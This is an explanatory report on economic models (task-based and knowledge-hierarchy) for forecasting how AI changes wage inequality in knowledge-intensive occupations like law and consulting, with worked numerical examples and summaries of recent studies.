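# Predicting How AI Changes Wage Inequality in Knowledge-Intensive Occupations: Knowledge-Hierarchy Models and Task-Based Models

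## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of model

Wage inequality is the spread of pay among workers. Economists use two families of model to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will change it in expert occupations such as law, consulting, finance and software. A task-based model treats work as a set of tasks done by people or machines, and pay depends on how those tasks are divided. A knowledge-hierarchy model (or hierarchy model) describes a firm in which less knowledgeable people attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. An economist can apply both models to the same AI system and forecast rising inequality with one and falling inequality with the other.

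Suppose an associate at a law firm, a junior lawyer on a salary, spends eight hours on the first draft of a contract. A partner, a senior lawyer who usually owns a share of the firm, spends an hour answering the associate's questions and correcting the draft. The firm then buys an AI system that produces a decent first draft in minutes. Does the pay gap between the two lawyers grow or shrink?

AI could either narrow or widen the pay gap between the associate and the partner. With the AI's help, the associate might write drafts that used to require five years of practice, and might have fewer questions for the partner. Drafting skill, which the partner has more of, would then earn less, and the gap would narrow. Or the partner might give the drafting straight to the AI, check the output, and finish several contracts in the time that one used to take. The partner's judgment would then apply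 to far more work, no one would pay for the associate's eight hours, and the gap would widen.

Some of the legal press already leans towards predicting that AI will widen wage inequality. An opinion piece, Canadian Lawyer's *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* (2026), argues that senior judgment becomes the constraint as AI absorbs the work that juniors used to do. Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* profiles a firm that the lawyers Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand founded on that plan. But one firm can do without associates and not change the market wage for associates. That wage depends on what other firms offer, how much more legal work clients order once it gets cheaper, and how many people could do a partner's job. Anecdotes about single firms don't cover these factors, which is why a model of the whole market is useful.

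### Knowledge-intensive work and tacit knowledge

A knowledge-intensive occupation is one in which people earn their living solving problems that differ from case to case, using know-how that nobody has fully written down. Economists call this know-how tacit knowledge, an idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose 1966 remark "We can know more than we can tell" is often quoted in this literature. In the contract example, the partner's sense of which clause the other side will fight over is tacit, while the firm's template is written down.

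Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, treat tacit know-how as the defining feature of knowledge work. People acquire it by repeatedly seeing what succeeds and what fails, so it stays with individuals, whose time is limited. A law firm, for example, can't copy a partner's know-how the way it copies a template.

Older software could only do tasks whose rules a programmer could state. The central distinction in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) is between routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine tasks, whose rules people do not understand well enough to program. The paper's examples of nonroutine tasks include driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check. Modern AI learns from examples, so it can pick up know-how that nobody ever turned into rules. Forecasters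 therefore can't simply extend the record of earlier office software.

Knowledge-intensive occupations have no sharp boundary. Ide and Talamàs put the number of Americans in cognitive or knowledge-based roles at over 100 million in December 2024. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), counted 56.5 million full-time employees in management, professional and related occupations in the third quarter of 2026, out of 122.2 million full-time employees. The Bureau's count omits part-timers and the self-employed, but most of the difference probably comes from how broadly the category is defined, since the larger number must include many clerical and sales jobs.

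### Four gaps that a forecast can be about

"AI will raise inequality" could be a statement about any of four quantities, and they need not move together.

One kind of inequality being forecast is within-occupation inequality, the pay gaps among people who do the same job. In May 2025, a tenth of management consultants earned less than $60,640 and another tenth earned more than $171,640, according to *Management Analysts*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation.

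Wage gaps between occupations are distinct from gaps within them. The median consultant earned $101,860 in the same month, about twice the $50,980 median for all jobs. If AI held down every consultant's pay by the same proportion, the consultants' median would move closer to the median for all jobs, but the percentage gaps among consultants would stay the same.

The gap between junior and senior positions, as in the law firm example, overlaps with within-occupation inequality but is not the same thing. Two associates at different firms can hold the same position and earn very different pay. A partner who owns part of the firm may not appear in the official figures, because the Bureau leaves self-employed people out of both its weekly earnings series and its occupational pay data. Among consultants, 14 percent are self-employed. Juniors also work partly for the chance of promotion, since senior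 consultants supervise teams and a few become partners who concentrate on winning clients. A wider gap between junior and senior pay is therefore much worse if firms stop hiring juniors.

The last quantity is the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. When a law firm pays a software company for drafts that an associate used to write, money moves from wages to the owners of the software and computers. Wages among the remaining lawyers could become more equal while incomes overall became less equal. The split is awkward to measure for partners, because their income combines pay for their judgment with a return on owning the business.

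### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of wage inequality is the 90-10 ratio, which is pay at the 90th percentile (only a tenth of people earn more) divided by pay at the 10th percentile (only a tenth earn less). The figures below combine the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026), the consulting profile, and O*NET's *National Wages*, a page in a US database of occupations.

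| Group | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All full-time US employees, third quarter of 2026 | $634 a week | $2,919 a week | 4.6 |
| Full-time employees aged 25 and over with an advanced degree, third quarter of 2026 | $981 a week | $4,249 a week | 4.3 |
| Management consultants, 2025 | $60,640 a year | $171,640 a year | 2.8 |
| Accountants and auditors, 2025 | $56,020 a year | $144,090 a year | 2.6 |

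The weekly and annual figures come from different surveys, so small differences between them mean little. But the pay spread among people with advanced degrees is nearly as wide as in the whole workforce, and much wider than within consulting or accounting. A good part of the inequality among highly educated people seems to come from pay differences between occupations.

Theorists often prefer the top-to-bottom ratio, which is the highest pay divided by the lowest. It works well in models, where the top and bottom are well defined, but a single extreme salary can distort it in real data.

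The two ratios can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lowest-paid person in an occupation earns $50,000, the 10th percentile is $60,000, the 90th is $180,000 and the best-paid person earns $500,000. The 90-10 ratio is 3 and the top-to-bottom ratio is 10. An AI tool then helps weaker performers, raising the lowest pay to $55,000 and the 10th percentile to $72,000, while the 90th stays the same. A few top performers use the same tool to take on far more clients, and the best-paid of them now earns $880,000. The 90-10 ratio falls to 2.5 and the top-to-bottom ratio rises to 16. The 90-10 ratio does not reflect pay within the top tenth, where much of the change in professional firms may occur.

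A similar split appears within hierarchy models. In a numerical example from their 2004 article *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg modeled workers, who attempt problems, and solvers, who answer workers' requests for help. They cut the helping cost, the share of a solver's time that one request uses, from 0.8 to 0.2. The top-to-bottom ratio fell from 3.13 to 1.23 among workers and rose from 1.25 to 5.04 among solvers. The ratio for everybody together barely moved, from 6.25 to 6.3, so a forecast of that ratio alone would have missed both changes. The overall result also depends on how common hard problems are. When Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assumed that hard problems are as common as easy ones, overall inequality fell.

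Measured inequality also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose that of a hundred lawyers, twenty earn $60,000, sixty earn $90,000 and twenty earn $180,000. The 90-10 ratio is 3. If firms then lay off the twenty lowest-paid lawyers and don't replace them, the ratio among the remaining eighty is 2. Measured inequality has fallen by a third, although nobody got a raise and twenty people lost their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar warning that its overall median can fall even as the median in every age group rises, if the low-paid group grows.

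The baseline for these forecasts is also changing, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Between 2019 and 2025, US wages rose after inflation by 15.0 percent at the 10th percentile and 7.4 percent at the 90th, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. This lowered the national 90-10 ratio by between 6 and 7 percent, before adding any forecast effect of AI.

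### Two families of model

Economists developed both kinds of model because they were dissatisfied with an older approach, associated with a 1992 paper by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy. That approach divides labor into skilled and unskilled, and technology makes one kind more productive. It implies that progress favoring skilled workers always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too, even as the wage gap grows. Yet the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades. In *Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of task-based models, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo object that the older approach cannot represent machines taking work away from people. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg criticized it for taking the way firms organize work as given.

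Task-based models go back to Joseph Zeira's 1998 growth model, in which innovations move lines of production from labor to machines. Autor, Levy and Murnane were the first to use the idea to study inequality systematically. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine ones, and they estimated that this could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* generalized the model to low-, middle- and high-skilled workers and a range of tasks ordered by complexity. The economist takes as given how many workers of each kind there are, what machines can do and at what cost, and which workers are relatively better at which tasks (their comparative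 advantage). The model then yields who does which tasks and, through a wage formula, what each group earns on average. Acemoglu and colleagues sort American workers into 500 such groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born abroad, so a forecast about two lawyers in one firm needs further assumptions.

Hierarchy models start with *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano 2000), which assumes that it is difficult to match a problem with the person who knows how to solve it. The sensible arrangement is then for most people to learn the common problems and for a few specialists to handle the rest. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2004) added differences in knowledge between people, which let them work out pay. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg 2006) is a fuller version in which people also choose how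 much to learn. In it, pay differences are wider when people form firms than when everyone works alone. The model takes as given how knowledge varies across people, how common hard problems are, and the helping cost. It predicts who becomes a worker, who becomes a solver and who works alone, who teams up with whom, how many workers each solver supports, and what everybody earns.

Each kind of model leaves out something the other focuses on. Ide and Talamàs criticize models of automation for often overlooking firms, and standard task-based models do leave out workers asking colleagues for help. The basic hierarchy model ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so a more knowledgeable person can do everything a less knowledgeable one can. It therefore can't represent an associate who is bad at negotiation but better than the partner at research.

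Policy debate has mostly used task-based models. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* summarizes four frameworks that the economist David Autor uses to tell the history of the subject, and none of them is the knowledge hierarchy. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) cover teams and organization but name growth theory and the task framework as the two main approaches. They also point out that most such models compare one settled state of the economy with another and skip the spells of unemployment and slow job changes in between. This limit applies to both families here, so a forecast from either does not show when the changes will happen.

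### The steps of a forecast

Whichever family a forecaster prefers, the work goes in roughly this order.

1. Choose the pay gap and the measure. For the law firm this might be the income of the median partner divided by that of the median associate, with a decision, made in advance, on whether partners' profits count as pay.
2. Describe what the AI does. It may take over drafting altogether (automation), let the associate draft faster (augmentation), or let someone with less training do the job (simplification). For a hierarchy model, the description has to cover whether the AI can take on work itself or can only advise the person who does it, and whether it knows about as much as the associate or as much as the partner. These are partly choices that developers, firms and lawmakers make. Autor warns against treating the effects of technology as a fate that one can read off in advance, so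 an honest forecast begins with "if".
3. Build the model. Put numbers on everything that it takes as given, then work out pay before and after the AI arrives.
4. Look for a rival prediction by describing the same AI in the terms of the other family. If the two disagree about the sign, find the assumption responsible, because the forecast hangs on it.
5. Check against data, and above all against the things on which the rivals disagree. Pay is the obvious one, but hiring of juniors and the number of juniors per senior may tell them apart sooner. The forecaster should write down beforehand what result would count as a miss.

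## How a task-based model turns AI into a change in pay

In a task-based model, firms give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose a law firm pays a junior lawyer $100 an hour and a senior one $300. In an hour, the junior can produce one unit of drafting or half a unit of judgment, such as deciding which clauses to fight over. The senior can produce 1.25 units of drafting or 2 units of judgment. A unit of drafting therefore costs $100 from the junior and $240 from the senior, while a unit of judgment costs $200 from the junior and $150 from the senior. The senior is better at both tasks, but the junior has a comparative advantage in drafting, so the firm spends least when the junior does the drafting and the senior handles the judgment.

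Now an AI system can draft for $20 a unit. The firm gives the drafting to the machine, and the junior could win it back only by working for less than $20 an hour. The firm would give the junior judgment work only if the junior's wage fell below $75 an hour. The firm saves $80 on every unit of drafting, so contracts get cheaper. Clients may then order more of them, and each one still needs judgment. A pay forecast has to combine the effects of the lost tasks and the extra demand.

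### The wage equation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did this for a whole economy in their 2022 article *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. In the form that Acemoglu and colleagues give it, the wage of one group of workers, g, is:

w_g = (y / ℓ_g)^(1/λ) × A_g^(1 − 1/λ) × Γ_g^(1/λ)

- w_g is the group's real wage.
- y is the economy's total output.
- ℓ_g is the amount of labor the group supplies. A larger group earns less per person, other things equal.
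- Γ_g (capital gamma) is the group's task share, meaning the value-weighted share of all tasks that firms assign to it.
- A_g is the group's productivity, which scales its output in every task by the same factor.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks: how easily production can use more of one task in place of another. Acemoglu and Restrepo set it between 0 and 1, so tasks mostly complement each other. Twice as many drafts won't let a firm get by on half the judgment.

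Automation shrinks Γ_g, so, unlike technical progress in the older approach of Katz and Murphy, it can lower a group's wage even while the economy grows. For small changes, and as long as displaced workers don't take over anyone else's tasks, the equation reduces to:

wage change = (1/λ) × (output growth − percentage of the group's tasks lost)

Every group shares the output growth (the productivity effect), but only the group that used to do the automated tasks bears their loss (the displacement effect). If markets are competitive, production has constant returns to scale and firms can get more capital at a constant cost, output grows by the amount that makes the average wage (weighted by income) rise by exactly what automation saves.

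Suppose the economy consists only of junior and senior professionals, each group earning half of all income, and λ is 0.5. Machines take over a tenth of the juniors' tasks and cut their cost by roughly 30 percent. The saving is 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 percent, or 1.5 percent of income, so the average wage rises by 1.5 percent. For that to happen, output must grow by 5.75 percent. The juniors' wage then changes by 2 × (5.75 − 10), or −8.5 percent, and the seniors' by 2 × 5.75, or 11.5 percent. The table shows this case and three variations.

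| What happens | Juniors' pay | Seniors' pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take 10% of juniors' tasks and save about 30% on them | −8.5% | +11.5% | +1.5% |
| Machines take the same tasks but save only about 2% | −9.9% | +10.1% | +0.1% |
| As in the first row, but juniors can compete for some of seniors' tasks | −3.5% | +6.5% | +1.5% |
| Juniors become 10% more productive at every task they do | 0% | +10% | +5% |

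The gap between juniors and seniors widens by 20 points whether the machines save a lot of money or almost none. The size of the saving affects only the level of pay, because both groups share the productivity effect. Forecasting the ratio of senior to junior pay therefore doesn't require a precise estimate of the saving, but forecasting whether juniors end up poorer does. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that barely saves money "so-so" automation. It is the worst kind for the workers it displaces, because they lose their tasks and gain almost nothing from growth.

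In the last row, juniors become more productive but gain nothing, and seniors collect the whole benefit. The juniors' extra output lowers the price of the tasks they do, and with tasks as complements, the price falls far enough to cancel their gain. If λ were nearer to 1, they would keep some of it. Seniors benefit because cheaper drafting raises the demand for judgment. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a technology that "augments" workers must raise their pay.

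### Ripples and new tasks

The calculation so far left out that displaced juniors look for other work. Their lower wage makes them the cheapest option for some tasks that other groups used to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the ripple effect. Their propagation matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of groups competes, converts a shock to one group into wage changes for all of them.

For the third row of the table, suppose that for every 1 percent juniors' pay falls relative to seniors', firms move enough work from seniors to juniors to raise juniors' task share by 0.25 percent and lower seniors' by 0.25 percent. The gap then satisfies gap = 2 × (10 − 0.5 × gap), which gives 10 points, half of what it was. Juniors lose less and seniors gain less because juniors now compete with seniors for some of the work.

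This is probably too optimistic about juniors in expert work. Displaced associates can take on paralegals' work but can't simply start doing partners' work. Similarly, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that workers who lost routine tasks mostly pushed down the wages of less-educated workers. If these ripple effects run mainly downwards, they do little to narrow the pay gap at the top of a profession and spread wage losses to people below it.

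New tasks have the opposite effect to displacement. When technology creates work that only people can do, the people who do it gain task share and their wage rises. Radiology, for example, exists because of advances in imaging, and management consulting grew with new communication tools. New work also tends to pay well. It creates demand for expertise that few people have yet, and they earn a premium for it, according to *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of a 2026 working paper. The premium therefore probably goes first to whoever can learn the new work fastest, and in a law firm it isn't obvious whether that would be the associates or the partners.

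New tasks are the hardest part of the model to forecast. A forecaster can list the tasks in a lawyer's job today and guess which ones AI will take over, but can't list tasks that don't exist yet. Leaving new tasks out biases the forecast towards lower pay, and including them relies on a guess.

### What task displacement explains about US wages since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded in 2022 that 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure over the previous four decades came from falling relative wages among groups of workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

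Acemoglu and colleagues later ran a similar analysis for 1980 to 2016 and added a measure of new tasks. Among their 500 groups, losing 10 percent of tasks to automation went with a 12 percent fall in relative wages and an 8.2 percent fall in hours worked per person. Gaining 10 percent in new tasks went with an 8.5 percent rise in relative wages and a 26 percent rise in hours. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. Technologies that made skilled workers more productive explained at most a few percentage points of those differences. The 12 percent figure is also consistent with the invented example above, where the same loss of tasks widened the gap by 20 points without ripples and by 10 points with them.

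These are strong results for a single mechanism, but there are two reasons not to apply them directly to lawyers and AI. They compare group averages, so the 67 to 84 percent doesn't cover pay gaps between lawyers in the same group. The regressions also measure only relative wages, because the productivity effect raises all groups' wages equally and is absorbed into the constant term. They therefore don't show whether the displaced groups would have been better off without the machines.

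From 1980 to 2016, machines took over mostly routine tasks, and highly educated workers largely kept their share of tasks. AI that drafts contracts takes tasks from a different part of the wage distribution, so the same mechanism can have the opposite effect on overall inequality.

### Expert and inexpert tasks in the same job

In the standard task model, firms can split up work and assign each task to the cheapest worker or machine. Most jobs can't be split so freely. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, although someone cheaper could do it, because only the traveler knows what each receipt was for. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) builds this limit into a model of occupations as bundles of tasks, where each worker must do every task in the bundle that machines don't.

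The model ranks tasks by how much expertise they need. A person can do every task up to their own level and none above it, so only people who can do an occupation's hardest unautomated task can enter it. Each occupation also contains some generic tasks, which anyone can do and machines can't take over. Automation has the familiar effects of displacing labor and making people more productive in the remaining tasks. The model adds a new effect, which is that automating a task makes the expertise behind it unnecessary.

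If machines take over an occupation's easier tasks, its workers spend their time on the harder ones, produce more and earn more, but people without the expertise still can't enter. If machines take over the hardest tasks, less expert people can do the job and enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. In the model, pay and employment therefore move in opposite directions.

Autor and Thompson's main example is two office jobs that computers changed at about the same time. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept counting, weighing and shelving. A simple measure of exposure to automation would not have distinguished the two jobs. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million,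 while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

In the model, automation moves from easier tasks to harder ones. Pay in a given expert occupation keeps rising until machines can do the occupation's hardest task, then drops suddenly to the level of jobs that anyone can do. Several years of rising pay for, say, tax lawyers who use AI would therefore be consistent with either further increases or an imminent collapse. The order from easy to hard is an assumption, though. Autor and Thompson note that the general structure allows automation in any order, and AI may well be better at some things that people find hard than at some things they find easy.

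To test the model on more than two jobs, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions, so that the measure didn't depend on their own opinions about each task. They treated rare words that turn up mostly in one field, such as "luminance", as signs of expertise, unlike common words such as "color". They scored the tasks of 303 occupations from a 1977 government dictionary and a 2018 database, and used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Then they compared the changes with pay and employment in 1980 and 2018.

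A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required was associated with about 18 percent higher wages. Holding the number of tasks constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5 percent lower employment. Separately, 10 percent more tasks was associated with about 3 percent higher wages and 14 percent higher employment. This is roughly what one would expect if changes in the number of tasks shift the demand for workers and changes in expertise shift the supply of people who qualify.

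A standard deviation is a very large change, however, about three-quarters of the gap in expertise between a proofreader and an electrician. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for only 3.5 percent of the variation in wage growth between occupations. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but the effect on wages in most occupations was small over those four decades.

In a more demanding test, Autor and Thompson calculated how the average expertise each occupation required would have changed if every routine task of 1977 had vanished. As this calculation predicted, wages rose where routine tasks had been the easy part of the job and fell where they had been the hard part. This helps explain why the number of routine jobs shrank without their pay consistently falling.

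However, the wage increase is much larger than the measured gain in expertise would imply. A predicted gain in expertise of one standard deviation went with a measured gain of only about 0.04 standard deviations, but with wages about 5 percent higher. At the first test's rate of 18 percent per standard deviation, a gain of 0.04 should raise wages by less than 1 percent. Either the measure of expertise change is very noisy, which is plausible because it compares two documents written in different styles, or the prediction picks up something else about these occupations. The employment result is weaker still, and is statistically significant only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations that collapsed, including telephone operators.

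Descriptions of managers' and executives' jobs are vague ("prepare plans", "improve efficiency"), so these jobs score low on expertise, and the usually positive link between expertise and pay turns negative among them. The measure may therefore work worst in the occupations most relevant to this report.

Still, the distinction is the most useful addition to the task model for forecasting pay in expert work. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies it to AI and argues that a single technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations and so increase inequality. Whether AI does this in a given profession depends on which tasks it leaves to workers.

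### Drafting and judgment: a worked example

*Expertise* is about the average pay of an occupation. In its model, everyone who qualifies for a job is equally good at it, so the model cannot predict pay gaps within an occupation. Autor and Thompson also could not determine how much of the fall in average pay came from lower pay for existing workers and how much from lower-paid newcomers.

A pay gap within an occupation requires people who differ in how well they do each task. In the wage formula from *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026), a person's pay is the price of what the occupation sells, times a factor for labor's share of revenue, times the person's productivity in the tasks that machines don't do.

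In this version of the two-lawyer example, each lawyer handles whole contracts, including both drafting and judgment. The two tasks count equally, and output is the geometric mean of the lawyer's scores, which is the square root of the product of the two scores. The junior scores 1 on drafting and 0.5 on judgment, for an output of √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71. The senior scores 1.25 on drafting and 2 on judgment, for an output of √(1.25 × 2), or 1.58. The senior therefore earns 2.24 times as much as the junior.

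| What AI does | Junior's productivity | Senior's productivity | Senior-to-junior pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| Automates drafting | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Automates judgment | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Simplifies judgment, so the junior scores 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Doubles both lawyers' drafting speed | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Automates drafting and simplifies judgment | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

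The senior is 1.25 times as good as the junior at drafting and 4 times as good at judgment, and the starting ratio is the geometric mean of these two leads, 2.24. Automating a task removes its lead from the average, so the ratio rises to 4 if AI takes over drafting and falls to 1.25 if it takes over judgment. Automation therefore widens the gap when it takes over the task on which juniors are nearly as good as seniors, and narrows it when it takes over the task on which they are far behind. Partial automation has a smaller effect. If AI takes over half of the drafting, the ratio rises to about 2.7.

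Simplification leaves the task with people and shrinks the lead, from 4 to 2 in this example. Like assistant-only AI in hierarchy models, it gives the most help to the people who know least. Augmentation that speeds up both lawyers equally doesn't change the ratio.

The last row is the most realistic for most law firms, since the same AI system will probably both draft contracts and explain which clauses are unusual. In that row, the two effects nearly cancel. Once AI has taken over the drafting, it would have to raise the junior's judgment from 0.5 to about 0.9 to bring the ratio back to 2.24. Anyone who forecasts a narrower gap is therefore assuming an even larger improvement in judgment. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the decisions juniors make with and without AI.

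Both lawyers sell the same product, so the price of a contract multiplies both their incomes and cancels out of all these ratios of senior to junior pay. The labor-share factor cancels too. This makes the ratio much easier to forecast than either lawyer's pay, because nobody has to guess how many more contracts clients will order. But the ratio does not show how much either lawyer earns. Once AI does the drafting, a 30 percent fall in the price of a contract would cut both their incomes by about half, since firms would also buy less AI for each lawyer, and the ratio would still be 4.0.

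Autor and Thompson's entry effect works through that price. If AI takes over judgment, many more people can do the job and the price falls. The pay gap among lawyers shrinks to 1.25, but lawyers on average earn less relative to other occupations. Pay within a profession can thus become more equal because its senior members' skills are no longer scarce.

The figure of 4.0 assumes that firms give each lawyer as much AI drafting as that lawyer's judgment can put to use, so the senior gets four times as many drafts as the junior. If the firm instead gave every lawyer the same fixed quota of free drafts, their outputs would differ only by the square root of the senior's remaining lead, as in the original formula. That ratio is 2.0, which would make the gap slightly narrower than before AI. Limits on how many clients one senior can see would have a similar effect.

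The junior may also leave. If the senior still earned $300 an hour, a ratio of 4.0 would cut the junior's pay from $134 to $75. A junior who could make $100 elsewhere would quit, and the measured pay ratio among the lawyers who stayed would be below 4.0.

Finally, the price cancels only if juniors and seniors do the same mix of work. In the firm at the start of this section, the junior drafted and the senior judged, each at a different price, and the senior earned three times as much. If the price of a draft fell by a fifth and the price of judgment stayed the same, the junior would earn less even if no machine took over the job, and the ratio of senior to junior pay would rise from 3 to 3.75. In the table, where each lawyer does both tasks, a drop in the cost of drafting that helped both lawyers equally left the ratio at 2.24.

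## What estimated task-based models predict, and where they are weak

The two-lawyer example used invented scores. To forecast the pay of real people, an economist has to estimate how good each person is at each task and what AI does to each task, then work out how people change jobs and how prices respond. Several teams have done this since 2025 with closely related models. Their forecasts differ on whether pay gaps will widen, mostly because the teams make different assumptions about what AI does.

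### Althoff and Reichardt's forecast of narrower gaps

The most detailed forecast comes from Althoff and Reichardt. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has recorded the jobs and wages of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 throughout their careers. Participants also took a military aptitude test when they were young, and Althoff and Reichardt used the scores to measure manual, math, technical and verbal skills. They measured social skills with questionnaires about sociability and self-esteem.

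They also needed to know how much skill each task requires. O*NET rates whole occupations, so they asked language models to rate 19,530 tasks on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. Combining these ratings with the wage data, they estimated that someone who falls one point short of a task's requirement in one skill is 4.3 percent less productive at that task. The penalty depends on the square of the shortfall, so someone two points short is about 16 percent less productive, and someone three points short about a third less.

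Simplification narrows pay gaps in the model because of the shape of this penalty. If AI lowers a requirement by one point, a person who was three points short becomes 25 percent more productive at the task, a person who was one point short becomes 4.5 percent more productive, and a person who already met the requirement gains nothing.

Language models also estimated how much time AI would save on each task, whether it could complete at least 90 percent of the task's components (which counted as automation), and how much skill a person using it would still need. Althoff and Reichardt made these estimates for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. It automates 22 percent of tasks, and the most common change in a skill requirement is a fall of one point.

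The 90-10 ratio falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario, 24 percent in the moderate one and 33 percent in the rapid one. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent. On their own, augmentation would raise them by 22 percent and automation by 8 percent, while simplification would lower them by 3 percent. Simplification lowers the average because people in the model learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, and they learn less once AI makes the tasks easier. But without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

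The predicted outcomes are poor for much knowledge-intensive work. Verbal skills lose the most value, and law is among the college majors whose returns fall most relative to the average major, although the differences between majors are only a few percentage points. Of 22 broad occupational groups, office support, business and finance, and legal work have the weakest growth in total pay. The group that includes management consultants loses 3 percent of its jobs, and its average pay stays flat while average pay across the economy rises by 28 percent.

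All these figures are for an economy in which everyone uses AI. In practice, people with less education have taken it up more slowly, so Althoff and Reichardt added a cost of adoption. They set the cost so that the model matched survey data on who used AI at work in 2024. It came to 22 to 28 percent of a worker's output and was highest for the people who learn most slowly. With this cost included, the 90-10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and the average wage gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.

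The cost is probably too high for a long-run forecast, since 2024 was early and tools tend to get easier to use. Still, the forecast of the pay gap seems much less sensitive to assumptions than the forecast of the pay level. Changing one assumption removed nearly all of the average gain but less than half of the fall in inequality.

Before AI arrives, the model produces a 90-10 ratio of 2.96, while the ratio in the survey data is 4.01. The best-paid 1 percent get 2 percent of all pay in the model and 5 percent in the data. The percentage changes it predicts may still be about right, but the model is of little use for predicting the pay of star lawyers or bankers.

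### Winners and losers with the same job title

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model what happens inside an occupation when AI takes over one of its tasks. In their model, each worker has a separate skill level for each of 38 kinds of task, and occupations weight these tasks differently. A worker's pay depends on the weighted average of their skills. When AI takes over a task, that task's weight drops to zero and the weights of the remaining tasks grow in proportion.

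Displacement and productivity effects then combine to shift pay across the whole occupation. The pay of someone who stays in the job also changes depending on whether they are better at the remaining tasks than at the automated one.

Suppose two lawyers have jobs in which document work and client work count equally. One scores 2 on documents and 1 on clients, and the other scores 1 on documents and 2 on clients. Each lawyer's productivity is the geometric mean of the two scores, √2 or about 1.41, so they earn the same. If AI takes over the documents, the first lawyer's productivity falls to 1 and the second's rises to 2. Before any wage change common to the occupation, the first lawyer's wage falls 29 percent and the second's rises 41 percent, even though they have the same seniority and the same occupational exposure score.

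Freund and Mann apply this to large language models and predict that the losers will mainly be office workers who chose their jobs because they were good at processing information. Many leave for their next-best occupation and take a large pay cut. Colleagues who are better at coordination or dealing with customers stay and gain. The largest gains go to people who used to avoid these jobs because they were bad at the paperwork. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now hold the jobs. Someone checking a forecast against occupational averages could easily conclude that AI had helped the original workers.

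The 2025 model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. In a general-equilibrium version from April 2026, Freund and Mann find that moderate exposure helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, with large differences within occupations. Low earners gain more than high earners, as Althoff and Reichardt also forecast. But Freund and Mann expect the return to social skills to rise and the return to analytical skills to fall, whereas Althoff and Reichardt expect verbal and social skills to lose value and math to hold its value relatively well.

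The forecasts probably differ partly because AI affects work differently in the two models. In Freund and Mann's model, AI takes over information processing and leaves workers more time for dealing with people. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI also makes tasks that require social skill easier, so social skill pays less. A lawyer whose strength is handling clients therefore gains in the first forecast and loses ground in the second.

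### More people who can do the job

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, focus on pay gaps between occupations. They use Autor and Thompson's concept of an entry barrier and measure it in months of training. AI can raise demand for an occupation's workers by making them more productive, but it can also lower the barrier, which brings in more competitors.

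Hosseini and Lichtinger measured both effects using 19,265 task descriptions from 923 occupations. The language model GPT-5.2 rated, on a five-point scale, the expertise each task needs with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the share of tasks in the second-highest category, which typically need a year of training, fell from 30 percent to 8.4 percent. For the average occupation, the share of the workforce that qualifies rose by 11 percentage points.

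The effect is much smaller at the very top. If a job needs five years of training and AI cuts that to three, few newcomers qualify because few people have between three and five years. The estimated time savings from AI also keep rising with expertise. Productivity therefore rises in both upper-middle occupations and the most expert ones, but the added competition falls mostly on the upper-middle ones.

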